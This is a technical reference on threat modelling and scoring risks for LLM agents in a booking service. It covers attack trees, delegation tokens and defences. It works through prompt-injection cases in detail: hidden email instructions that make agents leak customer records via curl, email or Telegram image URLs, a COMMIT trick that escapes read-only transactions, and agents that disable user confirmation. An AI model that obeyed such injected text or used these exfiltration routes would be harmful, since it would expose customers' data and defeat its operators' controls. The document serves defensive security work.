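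4. The main agent, with an instruction to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days and an account that can cancel any booking, can issue a command that leaves out "unpaid", which leads to cancelled paid bookings and mistaken refunds, negatively impacting the bookings table, the customers and the payment process.

| Statement | Authority used | Hop | Steered by | Nearest OWASP threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
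| 1 | The product's database account | Sub-agent to main agent: nothing checks the owner | The malicious customer | T2, tool misuse |
| 2 | The sub-agent's refund token | Main agent to sub-agent: nothing ends the grant | The customer with the closed ticket | T3, privilege compromise |
| 3 | The product's database account | Developer to main agent: the shared login hides who acted | Anyone who can write to the support address | T8, repudiation and untraceability |
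| 4 | The product's database account | Developer to main agent: nothing limits the grant to unpaid bookings | The developer | T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviours |

The ownership check that would stop the threat in statement 1 would not stop the one in statement 2, because there the customer writes about their own booking from their own address. The only fault is that the token still exists, so the fix is to end the grant when the ticket closes or limit it to one refund.

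In statement 3, "steered by" covers a whole group because the threat model describes what could happen. The threat is that, after a real incident, investigators can't tell from the log which sender in the group was responsible.

The source in statement 4 is the main agent, which AWS's definition allows because a source can be an origin as well as an attacker. The developer is the only person in the "steered by" column and has the right to cancel bookings, so statement 4 does not describe a privilege escalation under the definition in *Conflux*. It would if the agent had read customers' booking notes before it wrote the command.

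Statement 4 also fits STRIDE poorly, so the developer can leave the `stride` field empty in the AWS interface and enter "Integrity" as the affected goal. AWS's *Review threats from a threat model* describes a summary chart that counts threats by STRIDE category. Anyone who relies on that chart could overlook statement 4, the only threat on this list that needs no attacker.

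## Building and scoring an attack tree

A threat statement names an action and its consequence but leaves out most of the steps between them. An attack tree fills in those steps. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and keeps breaking it down until every branch ends in something a person could try.

### How values move up a tree

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced the method with the example of a safe. The root is the goal, opening the safe. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. An OR node joins them, because any one is enough. To overhear the combination, the attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. An AND node joins those two steps. The steps at the ends of the branches are the leaves. The analyst supplies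 values only for the leaves, and the rest follow by rule:

| Value on the leaves | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if any child is possible | Possible only if every child is possible |
| Cost to the attacker | The cheapest child | The sum of the children |

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the safe's combination. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, presumably to pay thugs to make threats. Quadrupling the bribe only triples the cost of opening the safe, because the attacker switches to another path.

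In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) warns that a root such as "attacker compromises the agent" produces a tree that is just as vague three levels down. He suggests writing the root as a wish that states who wants what and why, for instance "As a malicious customer, I want other customers' records, so that I can sell them." A developer with a list of threat statements already has most of this. Each statement's source is the one making the wish, its impact and assets give the root, and its prerequisites become conditions along the path.

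### From assets to attack vectors

MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate on the booking service, starts from what the business could lose and works back to what an attacker could do:

1. **Assets.** The analyst takes these from the data flow diagram. The booking service has seven.
2. **Impact scenarios.** For each asset, the developer rates how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be. Low means limited harm and a quick recovery, Moderate means noticeable harm that takes effort to repair, and High means major disruption or loss with a long or impossible recovery. Each scenario becomes the root of a tree.
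3. **Objectives.** These are the things that must all happen for the scenario to occur, so an AND node joins them.
4. **Techniques.** These are general ways to achieve an objective, such as indirect prompt injection. The analyst finds them in catalogues such as OWASP's.
5. **Vectors.** A vector is a technique at a particular place in this deployment, such as indirect prompt injection through a support email. Vectors are the leaves.

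The booking service has nine impact scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| IS1 | API keys leak | High |
| IS2 | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| IS3 | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| IS4 | An attacker poisons the agent's long-term memory | Moderate |
| IS5 | Heavy queries disrupt the booking platform and payments | High |
| IS6 | Customers' personal data and booking records leak | High |
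| IS7 | A configuration change weakens security controls | High |
| IS8 | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| IS9 | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up their credentials | High |

Each tree has two objectives. An attacker must manipulate the model and also get the data out (a leak), cause an unauthorised action (corruption) or cause excessive use of resources (a disruption). In an accident, unexpected model behaviour replaces manipulation. The analyst includes only vectors that exist in the deployment. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that drafts such trees from a code repository.

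### The scoring rule

Each vector's likelihood depends on two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires:

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs Low skill | Moderate skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. It is High if no control applies. A second table combines it with the fit:

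| Capability fit | Residual likelihood Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An objective takes the highest likelihood among its vectors, on the reasoning that an attacker chooses the easiest one. The scenario takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives, because all of them must succeed:

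likelihood of scenario = min over objectives (max over vectors)

A third table turns likelihood and impact into a risk score:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

Each score is the product of the two ratings, with Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. The scores rank scenarios but do not measure losses, so a 9 does not mean three times the expected harm of a 3. Eight of the nine scenarios have High impact, so those eight cannot score below 3.

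### Stealing the customer records

In the published version of IS6, the single agent follows instructions hidden in a malicious customer's attachment, queries the customer records through the shell and sends the results out, all in one turn.

```
Other customers' records reach a malicious customer     (AND)
├─ Manipulate the model                                 (OR)
│  └─ Hidden instructions in a support email
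└─ Send the records out                                 (OR)
   ├─ Run curl in the shell
   ├─ Send an email
   ├─ Put the data in the address of a Telegram image
   └─ Put the data in the address of a Telegram link
```

The drawing shows only the injection route that this customer uses. The Telegram routes work through the agent's reply to the developer. If the reply contains an image whose web address includes the stolen data, Telegram fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server. A link sends the data only if the developer clicks it.

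The first control is to run shell commands in a Docker container with no network connection. This stops `curl`, a command-line program for transferring data, but not the other routes, because OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the container. Van hamme and colleagues then add an allow-list, which restricts the addresses the agent may write to, and output sanitisation, which removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data.

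| | Default | Container without network | Container, allow-list and sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `curl` | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Telegram image | High | High | Low |
| Telegram link | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Send the records out** (highest) | High | High | Low |
| **Manipulate the model** | High | High | High |
| **Likelihood** (lower of the two) | High | High | Low |
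| **Risk** | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The likelihood of manipulating the model stays High throughout, because the agent is supposed to read customers' email. The allow-list and sanitisation depend on the container, because adding them without it would leave `curl` at High and the risk at 9.

The result of 3 also depends on a skill rating. In the combination table, a vector with High fit cannot fall below Moderate, however good the controls are. The customer has Low capability, so the final column is correct only if every way out requires at least Moderate skill. The table above assumes Moderate skill, which makes each combined likelihood equal to the residual one. If an analyst decided that asking a hijacked agent to send an email takes little skill, the final score would be 6.

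The same check gives an odder result for IS5, in which a competitor plants an instruction on a web page and the agent runs a query that joins the bookings table to itself. With 10,000 bookings, that query produces 100 million rows. Van hamme and colleagues report that time limits, cost checks and connection limits reduce the risk from 9 to 3. But the competitor has Moderate capability, so under the tables, the risk can be 3 only if every such query requires High skill, which is hard to accept for a one-line query.

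The allow-list rating is doubtful because the attacker in IS6 is a customer, and an allow-list that lets the agent answer customers will include the attacker's address. Unless another control checks what the reply contains, the email route should stay at High and the risk at 9.

The Low rating for `curl` in the container also depends on the agent being unable to change the settings that confine it, which is the subject of IS7. In a report on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes how an adversary who has compromised the agent could change its configuration, turn off user confirmation and run commands directly on the host machine.

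### The wrong update, with no attacker

In IS8, the agent cancels paid bookings by mistake. The two objectives are that the model writes a wrong command and that the command changes data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first Moderate. The second is High by default, because nothing limits what the agent can write. The lower rating is Moderate, which combined with High impact gives a risk of 6.

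If the developer gives the agent a read-only database role, the second objective falls to Low and the risk falls to 3. The container would make no difference, since the agent must still reach the database to do its work.

An accident has no attacker capability to rate, so the analyst rates how likely the event is to happen by itself. The published ratings are consistent with taking the lower of this inherent likelihood and the residual likelihood. With the combination table, the risk would have been 9 before the control and 6 after it. Accident and attack scores come from different rules, which matters when an analyst compares them.

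The impact rating is also open to question. In the impact assessment, database corruption is High if an adversary causes it and Moderate if it is accidental. MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating from any source, so the accident is also rated High. If it were rated Moderate, it would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only role. The developer might still prefer High, because the mistake cancels paid bookings and sends out refunds.

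The database itself has to enforce the read-only limit. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a server that ran each of an agent's queries inside a read-only transaction. PostgreSQL accepts several statements in one message, so a query that began with `COMMIT` ended the transaction, and the statements after it could delete data. Such a control would not justify a Low rating. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest wrapping each write in a transaction that a person must confirm, but a query containing its own `COMMIT` could bypass the confirmation in the same way.

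### Adding one delegation hop

Van hamme and colleagues have demonstrated MATRA only on a single agent, and they expect it may need extensions for systems of several agents. The tree, ratings and scores in this subsection are this reference's own and not part of MATRA.

The published tree has no objective for authority, because the agent that reads the email already holds the database password. Once the developer adds the support sub-agent, an attacker who controls the program that reads the mail does not automatically have access to the records. The tree needs a third objective:

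```
Other customers' records reach a malicious customer     (AND)
├─ Manipulate the support sub-agent's model
├─ Hold authority to read other customers' records      (OR)
│  ├─ Get the main agent to look them up
│  ├─ Use the sub-agent's own token on other bookings
│  └─ Find a stronger credential
└─ Send the records out
```

In the first design, the sub-agent sends free-text requests to the main agent, which answers them using the database password. In the second, the sub-agent receives a token for one support ticket. The bookings service returns only the records of the customer whose verified address was used to open that ticket, and the main agent must use the same token when it acts for the sub-agent.

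| Way to hold the authority | Skill needed | Fit | Free-text requests | One ticket, enforced by the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the main agent to look them up | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low |
| Use the sub-agent's own token | Moderate | Moderate | Not available | Low |
| Find a stronger credential | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Hold authority** (highest) | | | High | Low |

The last route has a Moderate residual likelihood in both designs. The sub-agent has no shell to search for passwords, but the main agent might copy one into the sub-agent's instructions.

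The other two objectives stay at High, since the sub-agent still reads strangers' mail and can send email. In the first design, all three are High, so the risk is 9. In the second design, the lowest is Low, so the risk is 3. The published controls reach the same score by blocking the routes by which data can leave, which is difficult for a business that has to write to its customers. The ticket limit lets the sub-agent reply to anyone, because it has no one else's records to send.

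Small changes to the second design or its ratings undo much of the gain:

| Change | Hold authority | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is only an instruction in the sub-agent's prompt | High | 9 |
| The main agent still answers free-text requests with the password | High | 9 |
| The token is narrower than the developer's access but covers all bookings | High | 9 |
| A log that the sub-agent can read contains a stronger credential | Moderate | 6 |
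| The analyst decides that asking the main agent takes only Low skill | Moderate | 6 |

With the narrower token, attenuation holds, but the scope still includes everything the attacker wants.

Other attacks are also still possible at a score of 3. An outsider who can open a ticket in another customer's name still gets that customer's record. That attack belongs in a separate scenario with a smaller impact. *Bounded Agents* reports that some of the risk remaining under its own delegation limits comes from misuse within the authorised scope, such as a permitted action with a harmful argument. For example, the sub-agent could still move the right customer's booking to the wrong day.

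### Several moderate paths

Taking the highest likelihood is appropriate when the attacker makes one attempt and picks the best route. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of these methods, attributes this attacker model to Yager, who considered it more realistic than the alternative. The model is less realistic for an open inbox, where the attacker can try one route after another.

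If two independent paths each succeed with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, but taking the maximum gives 0.3. With five such paths, the chance is 0.83 and the maximum is still 0.3.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They partly address this by also looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible vectors together. In IS6, cutting the container's network leaves the score at 9 but reduces the ways out rated High from three to two, so the developer can see progress that the score doesn't reflect. They give no rule for turning that view into a number, and they leave a formal way of combining paths to future work.

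Taking the lowest likelihood across objectives can instead make the score too high. If an attacker achieves each of two independent objectives half the time, they achieve both only a quarter of the time, but the rule gives one half. A MATRA score can therefore be too low or too high, depending on the shape of the tree.

### One email can achieve several objectives

However, the objectives in these trees are rarely independent. The text that takes over the model usually also specifies which records to fetch and where to send them. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) describes independent attack steps as the standard assumption in trees that use probabilities. *ATAG* (2025), which builds attack graphs for agent applications, multiplies risk values along a path.

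Suppose that manipulation and exfiltration each succeed in 30% of attempts, and always in the same attempts because one email causes both. The whole attack then succeeds 30% of the time. Taking the minimum gives the correct answer, while multiplying gives 9% and understates the risk by more than a factor of three. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so the minimum is never too low when every objective must succeed. MATRA's rule of taking the minimum is crude, but it is safer here than multiplying, which only looks more precise.

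Controls can fail together too. In *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, Schneider (2026) warns against multiplying their bypass rates, because one payload may defeat several of them. Suppose two filters each let through 15% of hostile emails. If the filters fail independently, 2.25% of hostile emails get past both, but if the same emails fool both filters, 15% do.

MATRA's ratings can have this problem. An analyst might rate exfiltration Low because the model checks each reply before sending it, but an email that has hijacked the model has probably disabled the check too. The analyst can avoid this by rating each objective as if the attacker had already achieved the others. Exceeding the ticket limit would still be rated Low, because the bookings service enforces the limit whatever the model outputs.

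### Authority that merges or loops

In a tree, each node has one parent, but delegation often breaks that pattern. One stolen credential might give an attacker the authority to read records and a way to send them out, so the same leaf would belong under two objectives. The diagram is then a graph rather than a tree, and some calculations give wrong results.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give an example in which an attacker must achieve two objectives. Step *a* or *b* achieves the first, and *b* or *c* achieves the second. Steps *a*, *b* and *c* cost 3, 2 and 4 respectively. A bottom-up calculation chooses *b* for each objective and counts it twice, giving a total of 4. The minimum cost is actually 2, because the attacker needs to perform *b* only once. They prove that finding the minimum cost is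 NP-hard in general, so exact calculation can become impractical for large graphs.

MATRA's rule escapes the problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove that the simple upward calculation is correct on graphs with shared nodes if the rules for OR and AND meet two conditions. Counting a value twice must change nothing, and a longer attack that contains a shorter one must not affect the result. Maximum and minimum satisfy both:

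max(x, x) = min(x, x) = x  and  max(x, min(x, y)) = x

The developer can therefore share nodes and score the graph as before. Anyone who adds costs or multiplies probabilities needs a different method. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) likewise notes that multiplying probabilities gives only an approximation when an attack graph contains loops.

The result covers shared nodes but not cycles, such as the one between the main agent and the support sub-agent. The developer can remove that cycle from the drawing by splitting the main agent into two nodes, one for when it acts for the developer and one for when it acts on a ticket.

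Removing the cycle from the drawing can hide a threat. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), two attacker-controlled websites led two agents to delegate work to each other in a cycle until the run failed, although no single step looked abnormal. A threat like this needs its own root under agent availability.

### How much the ratings depend on judgement

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that MATRA relies on experts to estimate likelihoods. They argue that using three coarse levels limits false precision, and that rating each node separately lets someone else check the ratings. They also suggest calibrating the ratings with results from attack tests or operational logs.

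Because the levels are coarse, a single disagreement can move the score a long way. MATRA rates manipulation of the model High whatever else the developer does. Another analyst could cite the low benchmark rates for Claude Opus 5 and rate it Low, and IS6 would then score 3 in the default deployment with no other control. High is the safer rating for an inbox that anyone can write to, but MATRA does not attach probabilities to its levels, so the scale cannot show which rating is correct.

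Other methods make the judgement easier to inspect, or replace part of it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, records a reason beside each likelihood. It gives prompt injection a 4, on a scale where 3 means "possible", because an attacker needs only ordinary access and no clinical knowledge. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) calculates likelihood from how exploitable the steps along a path are, and takes impact from the root. *ATAG* uses measured attack success rates for individual agents. These would suit the injection objective better than a guess, as long as the analyst does not multiply them along the path.

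Published attacks are another source of evidence. MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to get OpenClaw to run a script. The script planted lasting instructions that let the attacker send further commands from a remote server. For the booking service, this is good evidence that the web-page vector works, though it does not show how often it succeeds.

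Missing branches are harder to deal with than wrong ratings, because a path nobody thought of has no score. Van hamme and colleagues concede that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues behind it, but argue that when someone discovers a new technique, the tree's structure shows which objectives and scenarios the technique affects. Schneier advised handing the tree to another person to add nodes, and repeating this over several months if necessary. A solo developer could ask the accountant, who is more likely to know how someone might obtain a false refund.

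Schneider recommends labelling each node with the evidence behind it, starting with "assumed" for a control that nobody has tested. The ticket limit's Low rating and the risk score of 3 that depends on it would both be labelled "assumed" today.

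## Choosing controls and testing them against the threats

To change a label from "assumed" to "tested", the developer needs a requirement, meaning a statement about the system that a test could show to be false. For the threat that an attachment makes the support sub-agent email out the customer list, one requirement is that the bookings service refuses any request for a record outside the ticket, whatever either agent's model outputs. A tester can check this without the model or a crafted email by using the sub-agent's token to request every customer record directly from the service. If the service returns any records, the control has failed.

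*Delegation Without Trust* applies the same steps to agents that delegate to one another. It requires that an attacker who controls all of an agent's model output still cannot exceed the agent's granted authority, use a stolen credential elsewhere or act without leaving a traceable record.

### Four adversaries and eight requirements

| Adversary | In the booking service |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A customer's email gets the main agent to look up someone else's booking |
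| Token theft | An outsider copies the sub-agent's token from a log and uses it from another machine |
| Privilege escalation | Injected text leads the sub-agent to ask for permission to issue refunds |
| Compromised sub-agent | An attacker controls the sub-agent, whose token covers every booking when its task needs only one |

The paper derives eight requirements from these. The short names are added here.

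| Requirement | What must hold | Adversaries it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Cryptographic evidence links the authority at every hop to a human's grant | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| Attenuation | No hop widens the scope | Confused deputy, escalation, compromised sub-agent |
| Binding | A token works only for the program that received it | Token theft |
| Short life | Tokens expire soon after issue | Token theft, escalation |
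| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Token theft |
| Revocation | A withdrawal reaches the enforcement points promptly | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| Audit | A tamper-evident record ties each privileged action to a delegation chain | All four, after the event |
| Outside enforcement | Infrastructure makes every authorisation decision, and the model makes none | All four |

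The other seven depend on enforcement outside the agent's model. A narrow, short-lived token is no protection if the model decides whether to respect the token's limits. According to the paper, a hijacked model would then grant access.

### What frameworks and standards provide

The paper first tests a runtime built to represent common practice. Its main agent gets one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to sub-agents and tools, and the model decides what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the runtime had none of the eight protections.

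The comparison of real software is more useful. It covers LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The LangGraph results come from running a real workflow with a script in place of the model and observing whether forbidden tool calls went through. The CrewAI and AutoGen results come from inspecting the code that executes tools, and the MCP results come from reading the authorisation specification of July 2026.

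LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met five others, but it provided neither attenuation nor audit. Using a script was sensible because the test was meant to show whether anything would stop a hijacked model, not how often models are hijacked. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add that layer themselves. These results apply only to the versions examined, which did not include OpenClaw.

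Running servers can also fall short of the specification. The paper cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% exposed tools without authentication.

The paper then compares nine standards against the same requirements. Besides those already described, they include OpenID Connect, which handles sign-in, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. Mutual TLS and DPoP make a caller prove that it holds the key its token is bound to.

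| Requirement | Standards that provide it directly | Standards that provide it in part |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Token Exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Attenuation | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange |
| Binding | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Short life | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
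| Rotation | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, Biscuit |
| Audit | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Outside enforcement | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

No standard covers the whole list, and none directly provides revocation or audit, so the developer would have to build both. The marks reflect the authors' own reading of the specifications, and individual cells are open to scrutiny. Macaroons get full marks for provenance, although they do not by themselves record who added each restriction. The paper's tables also contradict each other on MCP. The framework table gives it partial credit for rotation and revocation and none for audit, while the standards table does the reverse.

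### What the broker tests show

The paper combines these pieces in a broker of about 160 lines of code that sits between agents and tools. At each hop, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use, and it checks every tool call without using a model. It blocked all four adversaries.

The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as stripping a restriction from a token or using the child of a revoked token. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under a shared bearer token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

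The figure of 1.5 follows from the design, because the broker allows only what the grant lists and the grants in these scenarios listed 1.5 actions on average. The paper gives more weight to the fact that reach stays the same however large the environment grows, which is a real advantage. But if the developer granted the sub-agent access to 10,000 bookings, the broker would let a hijacked sub-agent read all of them. The experiment did not test the hard part, which is writing a narrow grant for a job in which customers ask for unexpected things.

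The forgery test mainly checks for programming errors. Without the broker's secret key, an attacker has to guess a signature, and 200,000 guesses cover a negligible share of the possible signatures of normal length. A real attacker would target the key or the identity that the token belongs to. When the attacker also had the victim's identity credential, the stolen token worked, as expected. The timing covers only the check, and a broker on another machine would add a network trip to every call.

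The authors' company sells a related product, LLM Shield. They have not released the broker, so others cannot repeat the tests, and they have not yet connected it to the frameworks or run it with a live model. The results are good evidence that the design is coherent and runs with little overhead, but much weaker evidence about how it would work in a real deployment, where someone has to translate actual tool calls into the broker's terms.

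Restrictions can get lost in that translation. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that means only "may send mail". The mail service validates it correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. To state what should hold, let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, E(M(P)) the effects those allow, and α a translation of the effects into the policy's terms. With ⟦P⟧ as the set of effects that the policy permits, the condition is:

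α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The condition covers every effect the controls allow, including those no agent has yet produced. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to cover unused permissions as well as observed behaviour. Testers who watched the support sub-agent answer every customer properly for a week would not learn that its token could also have deleted the bookings table.

### Harm inside the grant

*Delegation Without Trust* defines a confused deputy as an agent that has the authority for an action but uses it in a way nobody intended. The broker checks the signature, the revocation list, the caller's identity and the token's restrictions, but it has no information about intentions. "Blocked" can therefore only mean that the attacker wanted something outside the grant.

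Suppose a customer forwards a document to the support address and asks whether it is correct. A competitor wrote the document and hid an instruction in it for the agent to reply that the business is closing and that bookings have moved to another site. The sub-agent, whose token covers only this ticket, reads the right booking and sends the false reply to the right customer from the right mailbox. The token is genuine and current, its scope includes replying, and the audit log shows an ordinary exchange, so the business loses a customer even though all eight requirements are met.

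### Separating the plan from untrusted text

One response is to settle what the agent will do before it reads anything hostile. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the "plan-then-execute" design, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the boss commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. Hostile text in the calendar cannot add a third step, but it can rewrite the body of the email, and the false reply would get through in the same way.

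A stricter version limits what the agent can learn from hostile text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replaced the untrusted parts of web pages with placeholders. The agent can ask a separate model about the hidden text, but that model may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the attacks in a strengthened benchmark succeeded. On the researchers' own test sites, agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

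A wrong answer of the right type can still get through. If the sub-agent asks which day the customer wants, an attacker's text can supply a different day. *SPA* (2026) points out that such an attack does not need a hidden instruction, because an attacker's bank account number can fill the blank in a transfer the user requested.

For the booking service, the developer could write a dozen reply templates and fill them from the database. Hostile text might still cause the wrong template to go out, but it could not produce an announcement that the business was closing. Any question that fits no template would go to the developer.

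Separation inside each agent does not protect a chain of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates this with three agents that each use CaMeL, the defence that fixes its plan before seeing any tool output. A coordinating agent fetched a list of job applicants that contained a hostile line. It kept the list away from its own planner but pasted a summary of it into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The support sub-agent's free-text requests could carry a customer's words to the main agent in the same way.

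The proposed repair sends instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The worked attack supports the repair better than the drop from 0.2% to 0.0%, which is weak evidence.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a blunter barrier, in which the system permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The paper proves that any remaining leak is one the same plan would also have with a model that ignored injected instructions. The machine-checked proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

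Revoking the tools just after the email arrives leaves a gap in which an injected call can go out. The barrier would also stop the sub-agent from replying. The paper notes that its definition is satisfied by a monitor that refuses everything, so a tester has to measure completed work separately.

### Tracking where information came from

Besides the trust labels already discussed, information-flow control can use confidentiality labels, which list who may read something. Text made from two sources may go only to people on both lists. If the developer and the owner may read booking 4417, and the developer and another customer may read booking 5020, then for a reply that draws on both:

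{developer, owner of 4417} ∩ {developer, owner of 5020} = {developer}

The enforcement point would not send that reply to either customer, so the theft of the customer list would fail even if the main agent had returned the whole table.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built these checks into an agent called FIDES. It stopped every injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. It also hides untrusted results from the planner until they are needed. This let it complete 16% more tasks than a simple planner under the same rules when both used OpenAI's o1 model. Strict rules still reduce the number of tasks agents complete, by up to 30% in earlier systems of this kind, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

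None of this necessarily stops the false reply. Kolluri and colleagues' policy for outgoing messages allows a message to be sent if every recipient is allowed to read its contents, and a customer is allowed to read false information about their own booking. The developer could also require the text of a reply to come from trusted sources, but most replies draw on the customer's email and would then need a person's approval.

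### Limits on combinations

Some harm arises only when an agent combines several permitted steps. The forbidden pairs in *Bounded Agents* are one way to catch it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, instead track which files each file was made from. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

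Their monitor blocked actions that broke the user's rule or had an incomplete history. With one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 hostile runs, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. The monitor needs complete records. When the researchers removed some of them, the completion rate for legitimate runs dropped to 76.7%.

In the booking service, such a monitor could catch a customer list that the main agent had saved under a harmless name. When several agents share a budget, Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining allowance and reserving it in one indivisible step. Neither control would have stopped the false reply, because it involved no forbidden history and exceeded no limit.

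### Asking a person

A person who knows the business could spot a false closure notice immediately, but only if they still read the prompts. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading them.

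In a more worrying experiment from the same post, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company was arguing for its own alternative, an automated classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had few consequences. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, most would still get through. The classifier is also a model, so it does not meet the requirement for outside enforcement. It could still help as a second check on the meaning of a reply, where no fixed rule is available.

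Other research suggests why people stop reading prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had switched prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

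Better prompts help somewhat. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
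| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval that includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, and a developer who sees one false reply a year would probably be less alert.

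That makes it important to ask less often. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that takes the information-flow rules into account when it plans. It needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than an agent that asked before every consequential action. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole email, so that ten tasks listed in it need only one approval. This is risky for emails from strangers, because the endorsement would also cover any hidden text.

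An approval should cover one exact message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that if it covers only the tool, an injected call can use up the user's approval of a reply to send private data. The monitor then blocks the genuine reply.

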